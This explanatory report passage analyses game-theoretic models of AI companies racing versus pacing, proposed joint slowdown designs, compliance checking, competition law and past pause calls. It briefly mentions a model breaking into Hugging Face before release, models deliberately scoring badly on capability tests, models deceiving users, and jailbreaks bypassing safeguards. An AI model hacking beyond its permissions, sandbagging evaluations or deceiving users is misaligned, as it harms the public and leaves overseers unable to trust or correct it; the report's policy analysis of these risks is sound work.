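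Pacing here means advancing together at the speed of safety work. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader waits if waiting is in its interest. Let *g* be the speed of safety work as a share of full speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's profits rise with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which they fall as its rival's capability rises. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual danger does.

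If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the effective hazard is below this amount, racing is worth more to both firms, and they can't sustain pacing. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm's own profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)*α* when it races too. When the hazard is above this second amount, the firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival kept racing, so permanent racing can't be sustained. Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

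In the paper's example, safety work moves at half speed, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. If both firms start level at the safety limit, pacing is worth 0.40 to each and racing about 0.345, measured against current profits. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 if it races throughout and 0.3396 if it waits for a racing rival to catch up and then races again, so it races, even though both firms would be better off pacing.

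Those last two numbers differ by only 1.5%. A modest private benefit from restraint, such as keeping a few cautious customers, could reverse the choice.

The three cases follow from the model's assumptions, whatever the exact numbers. The example's values are not measurements, and Fudenberg and Koh chose the hazard to fall between the limits. Nobody knows where real AI companies fall relative to those limits. Real companies may also disagree about the size of the risk, while the firms in the model know it exactly.

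Faster safety work, a higher risk and more patience all favour pacing. The effect of risk means that firms race when the danger is smaller and cooperate only when it is larger. Because they count a disaster only as lost profit, a risk too small to slow them could still be far larger than the public would accept.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder, as in the repeated game. Suppose rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Applying the paper's formula to the same example shows that, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safe level, pacing survives a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest delay is about 0.09, so firms need to learn of their rivals' progress sooner when the risk of disaster is lower.

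In this version, a model earns money and creates risk only after deployment, though the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. The extra risk before release might discourage developers from racing in secret, but people outside the company would be exposed before anyone knew about it.

### What does a common rule change?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) looks at three companies during the "takeoff period", which begins when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5% of it, and the rest goes to serving customers.

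Each of the three companies keeps a basic value if it survives the period, and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning. In Gan's main calculation, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any one company leaves all three with nothing.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, at the level that maximises their total payoff. The race takes 18 months without the rule and 69 months with it.

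| | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06% alone | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

When one company slows alone, its rivals slow somewhat too, but the chance of catastrophe falls by only 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of that fall comes from the restrained company itself. If the other two had carried on at 50%, the model's formula for combining the risks would give about a 61% chance of catastrophe, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points.

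Rivals wouldn't always respond this way. For small changes, they slow down if the prize is large compared with a company's basic value, and speed up if the prize is small. The main calculation falls exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

The companies race for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates for the three of them, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. To compare these reasons, Gan adds up the risk over time into a cumulative hazard, *H*, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers *H* by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for the wait. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083. Ignoring the danger to others accounts for 0.005 of the difference, and the hope of taking the prize accounts for 0.075.

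More safety research doesn't remove the incentive to race. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies increase their capability research to 75%, the most they can. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but it is about 4% when companies with the same safety share follow a common rule.

Publishing every discovery immediately would remove the incentive, because nobody could get ahead. In the model, companies would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies would publish late, keep some work private and help foreign competitors. His model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control, not the danger of people misusing what the companies published.

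These percentages depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until racing companies chose to spend 50% on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller drop in percentage points. If the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest leads racing companies to choose 50%.

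The importance Gan assigns to the contest also depends on the order of his changes. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if he does it first, but only 39% if he first makes each company count all the danger from its own research. In the case with a 25% risk, the figures are 69% and 20%.

The conclusion that companies move faster when racing than under a common rule is more robust, but it depends on the assumption that delay makes them safer. In Gan's model, safety research continues during a slowdown, and each extra month reduces the later danger. If he assumes instead that this research produces no new knowledge, a slowdown only prolongs the time spent with dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

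Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, while Fudenberg and Koh find that profit-seeking firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace on their own. The results differ mainly because of when firms can act. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't watch a rival and speed up if the rival cheats, just like the two developers in a single round. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond at any moment. Real companies are somewhere in between, because they can change course but often can't see what a rival is doing.

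### Who pays for a fault?

In the simple game, a developer never gains by slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so in 2026, which suggests that their real payoffs were different. One likely reason is that a faulty release harms its developer, which the original payoffs of 5 and 1 leave out.

Suppose that racing leads to faults with an expected loss of 3. If the faults are ordinary bugs, only the developer that raced bears the loss. If they are catastrophes, both developers lose 3, even if one of them was careful. The table compares racing with slowing in each case, assuming that two racing developers are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one.

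| Cost of faults | If the rival slows | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Race 5, slow 3 | Race 1, slow 0 | Both race |
| 3 to the developer that races | Race 2, slow 3 | Race −2, slow 0 | Both slow |
| 3 to both if either races | Race 2, slow 3 | Race −2, slow −3 | Each copies what it expects of the other |

If an ordinary bug would do them enough harm, two competing developers need no agreement to slow down, because each does so to protect itself. To avoid a shared catastrophe, they have to trust each other. Both would rather slow down together, but a developer that expects its rival to race will race as well, since holding back alone would not protect it.

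This result depends on the assumption about two racing developers. If each adds its own separate danger, so that both lose 6 when both race, each does better by slowing, whatever its rival does. A developer's decision may therefore depend on whether it thinks its own model adds to the danger or only brings about sooner a danger that somebody else would soon have created.

Many ordinary faults do hurt the developer responsible. When Claude Code became forgetful, users could switch to another company's tool. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs and lost trust among business customers as ways that failures could hurt Anthropic's investors. Some benefits of caution likewise go to the developer that takes it. OpenAI's better isolation after the Hugging Face break-in also protects its own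 research systems.

*RealHarm* (2025), a review of published failures of chatbots and similar applications, found damage to the reputation of the organisation running the application in almost 90% of cases, and legal liability in just over 10%. Reputational damage is probably less common among failures in general, because unreported failures do little damage to anyone's reputation. The organisation running a chatbot is also not always the company that built the model, so the developer may avoid some of these consequences.

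Users sometimes pay for an AI tool's mistakes. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes a Californian case in which two law firms had to pay the other side $31,000 because their lawyers filed legal citations that an AI tool had invented, without checking them.

People who never used the product are in an even weaker position. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors about their risks. Their disclosures covered system failures far more often than harms to society, and the results suggest that disclosure caught up with incidents only where someone could hold the companies to account. Harms to society may still have posed a real financial risk that the companies failed to disclose.

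Drug companies also profit from being first. Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and customers keep these companies from racing to the bottom on safety by making them pay for more of the harm they cause. The same pressures could work for ordinary AI faults if buyers could tell which products were safe and courts could tell who was responsible.

Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. Even if the courts worked perfectly, it would have reason to count only a twentieth of the harm. A catastrophe might also stop the courts from working.

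Developers may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Both pause without needing an agreement if they fear losing control of it enough, and both race if neither does. In between, they may face the same problem of trust as the two developers, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races to overtake.

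Which of these happens depends on how much each side fears a catastrophe, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of researchers. They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Their evidence comes largely from open letters and opinion polls, which may not reflect what governments would do.

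The uneven case could arise between companies too. If the leader fears a catastrophe and the company behind it does not, building trust won't help, because the second company would race even if it were certain that the leader would slow down. Somebody would have to change the second company's payoffs. In the original game, a penalty of more than 2 for racing would be enough, provided the company expected to be caught. The penalty would make the company bear the consequences of the danger it creates, much as it already does with an ordinary bug.

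## What would a workable joint slowdown require?

A penalty for racing deters developers only if the rules define exactly what is forbidden and somebody can catch violations in time. Developers also need legal permission to coordinate, because competition law limits what rivals may agree on, and they need a way to deal with companies that never join. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that pacing has become popular even though "no one knows what that means". Several concrete designs now exist, but they would slow quite different things.

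### Six designs

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would do the same when they heard of the result. The first developer would contain the model, work out why it failed and add safeguards. Work would resume once the models met a safety threshold.

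If this scheme had existed in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on similar models too. The scheme's effect would have depended heavily on which models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett leave that open, along with the level of danger that should trigger a pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme: public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law. The weakness of a contract is that a developer can pay the penalty and carry on. They think the shared auditor is the best option developers might realistically accept, and that a law should eventually follow.

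A simpler agreement would set a minimum interval between frontier releases. With a six-month minimum, Anthropic could not have released Fable 5.1 or 5.2 when it did, but its staff could still have used both.

The AI Futures Project would go beyond its temporary pause in one of three ways. The government could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It could allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Or it could cap the existential risk each company creates at perhaps 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

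Amodei's proposed legal wait is a shorter version of the nine-month lag. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes him as suggesting "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the initial wait is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

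| Design | What it limits | What starts the limit | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Training, release and published research for similar models | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Models meet a safety threshold |
| Minimum release interval | Public releases | Each release | A fixed period passes |
| Minimum computing shares | Computing power for capability research | The rule takes effect | The government changes the shares |
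| Lag on research models | Use of new models in AI research | A model finishes training | About nine months pass |
| Amodei's wait | Use of much stronger models in capability research | A model finishes training | 60 to 90 days pass, or more if an agency decides |
| Risk ceiling | The risk each company creates | Assessors' estimate exceeds the ceiling | The estimate falls below it |

IFP, a Washington think tank, would have the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and at what level, before applying limits of this kind. The government would push companies to move resources elsewhere only once they crossed that level.

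Repeating the wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by less than the total time spent waiting, because researchers could still use the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Häggström reaches 84 days for the 14-day wait by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait, which he calls optimistic.

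Either figure is well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, though the wait is only one of his five principles for legislation, and another would block models whose capabilities had outpaced their safety. A limit on computing power might achieve more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the most explosive phase of AI progress by a year. They expect even that delay to be too short, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

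### Which of these would catch an ordinary fault?

Most of the proposed measures for a joint slowdown would not reduce the harm from ordinary faults. GPT-4o's flattery would not have triggered a coordinated pause, since flattery is not the kind of capability the tests measure. Minimum computing shares could even increase the harm, because companies would serve more customers with the models they already have, and a fault in one of them would reach more people.

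The AI Futures Project expects that, because of the nine-month lag, companies would often release a model to the public before using it in their own research. It counts this as an advantage because society would see new abilities early, but customers might also be the first to run into the model's faults. Amodei's shorter wait would help if staff used the new model for other work in the meantime and the company held back the public release until they had finished.

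A minimum release interval would directly limit how often companies release models, but they might put more changes into each release. It would also need an exception for releases that fix problems. For example, Fable 5.1's safeguards made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, so delaying it would have left users with the worse version for longer.

Mandatory testing before release, another of Amodei's principles, could catch ordinary faults if the tests covered them. A staged rollout would do more about common faults than any of the six designs, but none of the designs requires one. Developers have little need for an agreement to stage their rollouts, because they lose customers over ordinary bugs.

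### What can a regulator promise?

How strictly to limit development depends on what safety research achieves in the extra time, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can guarantee without knowing how much the research achieves. The regulator wants to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe under about 1% and to ensure that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake.

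Without any new safety knowledge, the last model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a company devoted all its computing power to this research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

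If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take 34 months and the regulator must break one of the two promises. It could keep both only if productivity were at least 57% of his assumed value, and at 57% no computing power would be left for development.

Gan compares six rules for dividing or restricting a company's computing power. He splits the AI Futures Project's pause into two versions and adds a rule that takes the computing power for safety research entirely from the customers' share.

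| Rule | What happens to computing power | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | Customers and safety research get fixed minimums | How the company classifies its computing; published safety research |
| Pause, serving customers | All of it serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Pause, with safety research | Safety research gets what capability research used | That capability research has stopped and safety work is genuine |
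| Lag on research models | Researchers use older models | Which model they use |
| Safety minimum | Safety research takes some from customers | How the company classifies its computing; published safety research |
| Risk ceiling | The company slows just enough and moves the freed share to safety | The risk itself, as assessors judge it |

If safety research makes less progress than expected, a ceiling keeps the risk steady but delays development. In that case, rules that fix how companies divide their computing power keep development on schedule but expose the public to more risk. A regulator who fears a foreign rival will prefer the computing rules because they make dates predictable, while one who mainly fears catastrophe will prefer the ceiling.

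To keep both promises, Gan suggests that a company first do only safety research, then follow the development path it would have taken at full speed. In his scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for research that would have taken half of it the year before. The rest goes to safety. The plan works if safety research is at least about 21% more productive than the bare minimum. At that threshold, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

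Over five years, customers would lose 13% of the value of the service. But they would lose all of it for the first two years, and a company seems unlikely to survive that without outside money. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with smaller losses needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1%.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that extra safety research can help even if development doesn't slow. Taking the computing power for this research from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario. For the same loss to customers, the best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages rest on much the same assumptions as Gan's model of the race,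 so the comparisons between rules are more useful than the percentages themselves.

The AI Futures Project regards a well-run risk ceiling as the ideal, because it would slow companies most when the danger was greatest. But the suggested ceiling of 1% a month per company is startlingly high. Three companies at that level would together create about a 40% chance of catastrophe within 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

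In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's own blog, Westover (2026) objects to relying on assessors at all. He argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, so assessors would fall back on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

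### What should an agreement measure?

Release dates are the easiest thing to check because they are public. But they give no information about models a company hasn't released, so checking them works only for an agreement about releases.

Proposals to limit AI development usually focus on computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. Casper (2025) adds that the measurements depend on agreed accounting rules. Without them, a company might use one model to generate training data for a second and report only the computing power used to train the second.

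A more basic problem with capping the size of training runs is that a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after two years a run at the cap could match what would originally have taken nine times as much computing power. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, concludes that thresholds based on computing power are at best a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

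Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026, gives stronger evidence. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 counts a model as frontier only if its training exceeds that number. Outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power used to train these models, and Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

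He also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms. A limit on all the computing power a company uses for research, like Larsen and Dean's 15%, would therefore slow progress that a cap on single training runs would not.

The remaining option is to measure capability itself. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined score from many tests, some private so companies can't train for them. A company could still make its model score badly on purpose. Auditors might detect this by giving the model a little extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

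*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with another measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers can follow it during training, so it could give earlier warning than a test of the finished model. But a model's text prediction can improve faster or slower than its performance as an agent.

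Limits on computing power work best when combined with measures of capability. Governments can set the limit in advance, then use capability scores to check whether it is tight enough. The AI Futures Project recommends adjusting its minimum shares this way.

### Checking that companies comply

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing. These are outsiders, for instance from METR, who have ongoing access to an AI company, much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

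That precedent has a mixed record. An American regulator had examiners inside Wells Fargo while the bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the regulator's own 2017 review found that it had missed opportunities to step in. Evaluators need somebody with the power to act on what they report. A small team also can't review everything that thousands of AI agents do, and may never hear about computing power that the company rents elsewhere. The AI Futures Project also proposes protecting and interviewing whistleblowers.

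Larsen and Dean propose that a company log every job on its chips, classify each one by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, the company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% to serve customers.

Many computing jobs are hard to classify as safety or capability research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Larsen and Dean would count such mixed work as capability research. Labeling errors matter more when the limit on capability research is tight. Suppose a company wrongly labels 4% of its computing power as safety research. If it reports using 64% for capability research, the real share is 68%, which is 6% higher than reported. If it reports 15%, the real share is 19%, which is 27% higher.

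Publishing all the results and most of the code from safety research would avoid some of these arguments. A company that used its safety allowance to improve capabilities would be giving the improvements to its rivals. But the AI Futures Project admits that a company might then keep its best models and methods out of safety research, which would make the research less relevant.

Companies could also get around the records, for example by paying another firm to generate training data, or by learning from their customers' conversations while reporting all the computing power as customer service. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and have auditors look for them. Alaga and Schuett warn that the model auditors test might not be the one a company releases, as happened when outside auditors tested OpenAI's GPT-4. Auditors could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released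 weights, but companies update models often, and each update would need a new check.

Verification between countries is harder. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that overall figures, such as the share of computing power used for training, would not expose a government determined to develop AI in secret. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable approaches for some kinds of agreement but severe political obstacles for others, especially detailed rules about AI in weapons. He recommends research now to make later inspections cheaper and less of a threat to national secrets.

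### How long would an agreement remain checkable?

In the repeated game, restraint lasted only if each side could detect cheating soon enough. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how the time available to do this could shrink during a pause. If two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, a country that secretly resumes work advances faster than it could have at the start of the pause, and the other has less time to notice and respond.

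In his example, the second country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. After a two-year pause, it would need only 5.7 months. As that time shrinks, inspectors must find a secret programme sooner, so monitoring costs more. Once the second country could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth.

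| Conditions | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| Standard example | Month 18.9 |
| Both sides also carry out verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not possible from the start |

The AI Futures Project's long-term plan includes a joint pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. None of these agreements would last that long. If the second country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

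The dates depend on Gan's assumed payoffs and on computing power doubling every six months. An agreement that also limited new chips should last longer and would reduce the burst of catch-up progress when it ended.

### When rivals agree to delay

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each planned to release a better model in January but agreed to wait until July. For six months, customers would pay for older models, and neither company would lose business to the other. A competition lawyer might compare this to two factories agreeing to produce less.

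Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on such agreements, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". According to the legal website Lawfare, courts treat plainly anti-competitive deals such as price fixing as automatically illegal, but for most others they weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. Lawfare calls coordinated pausing a hard case.

Safety may not count as a benefit in that weighing. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Developers would have a better chance arguing that a common testing standard makes their products more trustworthy. An agreement on which tests to run is therefore much safer legally than one on when to release.

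Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies behind them in September 2026, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, largely by publicly endorsing Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone. The court has yet to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

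European law poses a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. Companies usually have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies.

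Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer independently commit to pausing and share test results through an auditor, so that developers never discuss their plans with each other. They acknowledge that they aren't competition lawyers. An auditor offers limited legal protection, because US courts can treat a go-between as part of a conspiracy if the companies understand that they are all acting together.

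Companies could instead ask for permission. The US Justice Department restarted its business review letters in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). A company describes a plan, and the department says whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. ProMarket notes that medical suppliers got quick answers during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a letter does not rule out later enforcement or stop customers from suing.

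General guidance would help too, but the government withdrew its long-standing guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) responds to the agencies' February 2026 request for views on a replacement. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether a safety slowdown needed special protection or was already allowed under existing law.

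A law that requires every company to wait is the cleanest solution, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with their rivals. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. Amodei does not want the law to replace other protections. He says that states should be free to go further and that complying should not shield companies from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

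### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

American officials were mostly suspicious of joint action in 2026. In March a White House adviser said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief told Semafor that he wanted America to be an AI "giant" without companies breaking the rules on collaboration (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

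AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. According to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to keep challengers out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

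The suspicion is reasonable, but how much weight it deserves depends on how the slowdown is designed. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* distinguishes a freeze that holds each company at its present level from one that lets the others catch up with the leader. Holding every company in place would preserve the leader's advantage for as long as the freeze lasted, while letting the others catch up would erode it. Amodei's wait would also erode it if it applied only to models that advance the frontier.

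Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and that one that had fallen behind could do the same to catch up. They propose open test methods and whistleblowers to guard against this. Large fixed costs, such as permanent auditors, would still burden a small company more than Google. Parekh reports that Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not the few close to challenging the leaders.

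### Developers outside the agreement

Chinese developers are the outsiders that American companies mention most. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. According to Parekh, Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods. In Gan's example, which he fitted to these estimates, about 81% of the second country's early progress comes from the leader. At least at first, better security against theft and copying might therefore protect an American slowdown more than limits on China's own research would.

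The lead over China is long enough for some slowdown designs but not others. A 60-day wait would cause a delay of roughly four months, which would use up between half and all of a four- to eight-month lead if China did not slow down too. China probably would slow down, at least a little. A year's delay would use up about all of the time the AI Futures Project thinks is available. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably need an agreement with China.

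Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He also considers the case where China pools its computing power and American companies can't. If five American companies split the US total equally, each would have about 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project could use.

The best slowdown design also depends on whether a rival keeps racing. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down most near the end, when models are most dangerous. But Gan finds that if the second country keeps racing, a risk ceiling or a lag on research models can raise the total chance of catastrophe, even while lowering the chance that the leader causes one. Both rules slow the leader late, when the rival can catch up and have very capable models but less safety knowledge. Minimum computing shares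 spread the delay more evenly over time.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought worries about China were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. That reason is much weaker now that Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models. A joint slowdown can't affect copies already downloaded. If open-weight models trail the frontier by the same four to eight months, an agreement to withhold a dangerous ability from the public protects people for about that long, unless the slowdown also gives open-weight developers less to learn from.

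Alaga and Schuett propose that developers in a pausing scheme offer their frontier models only as hosted services, and that cloud companies be pressed to deny computing power to developers that ignore a pause. Denying computing power would constrain smaller developers outside the scheme, but not a large company or government with its own chips. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips to address this gap.

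### A delay that rivals already accept

Software companies have long coordinated a much narrower kind of delay, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the affected companies and keep the details secret while engineers prepare a fix. Google's team that searches for these flaws gives companies 90 days, then normally publishes the details whether or not the fix is ready.

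In mid-2017, Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, in most modern processors. Competing chip makers, cloud companies and software developers worked on repairs for months and planned to announce them together on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, and the news broke about a week early. The developers of some smaller operating systems had received no warning, so their users were exposed while the large companies' repairs were on the way.

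AI developers could handle jailbreaks in the same way. Some prompts get past several companies' safeguards. Whoever found one could send it to a neutral coordinator, and each company could add a classifier before anyone published the details. The companies would keep selling their products and competing, so the legal risk would be much lower than with an agreement to delay a model. A fixed deadline would stop a slow company from holding up everyone else. The coordinator should notify smaller developers from the start too.

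Limits on AI development would lack some of the features that make the disclosure of security flaws work. A security flaw usually has a recognisable repair, but researchers may not know how to fix a model that deceives its users, or be able to tell whether they have fixed it. The person who finds a security flaw can also enforce a deadline for repairing it by threatening to publish. Nobody has a comparable threat against a developer that secretly continues training.

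Even for jailbreaks, the method works best with hosted models. The publisher of an open-weight model could join the scheme and release a corrected version by the deadline, but once the details came out, the jailbreak would still work on every old copy.

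## Have developers and governments slowed AI down together so far?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories, including Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly.

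No leading developer paused. Google was training its first Gemini model by May, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. But nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during those six months, so someone looking only at public releases might have thought the letter had worked.

Companies promised safety measures rather than a slowdown. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test models before release. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, public figures including Richard Branson and Prince Harry called for a halt to the pursuit of superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that they accused technology companies of pursuing it without guardrails, oversight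 or broad public consent.

### What company leaders and staff asked for in 2026

Until 2026, most of the pressure to slow down came from outside the leading companies. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause. It wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). The company promised only that its research institute would explore the question with others, and did not propose using the option immediately.

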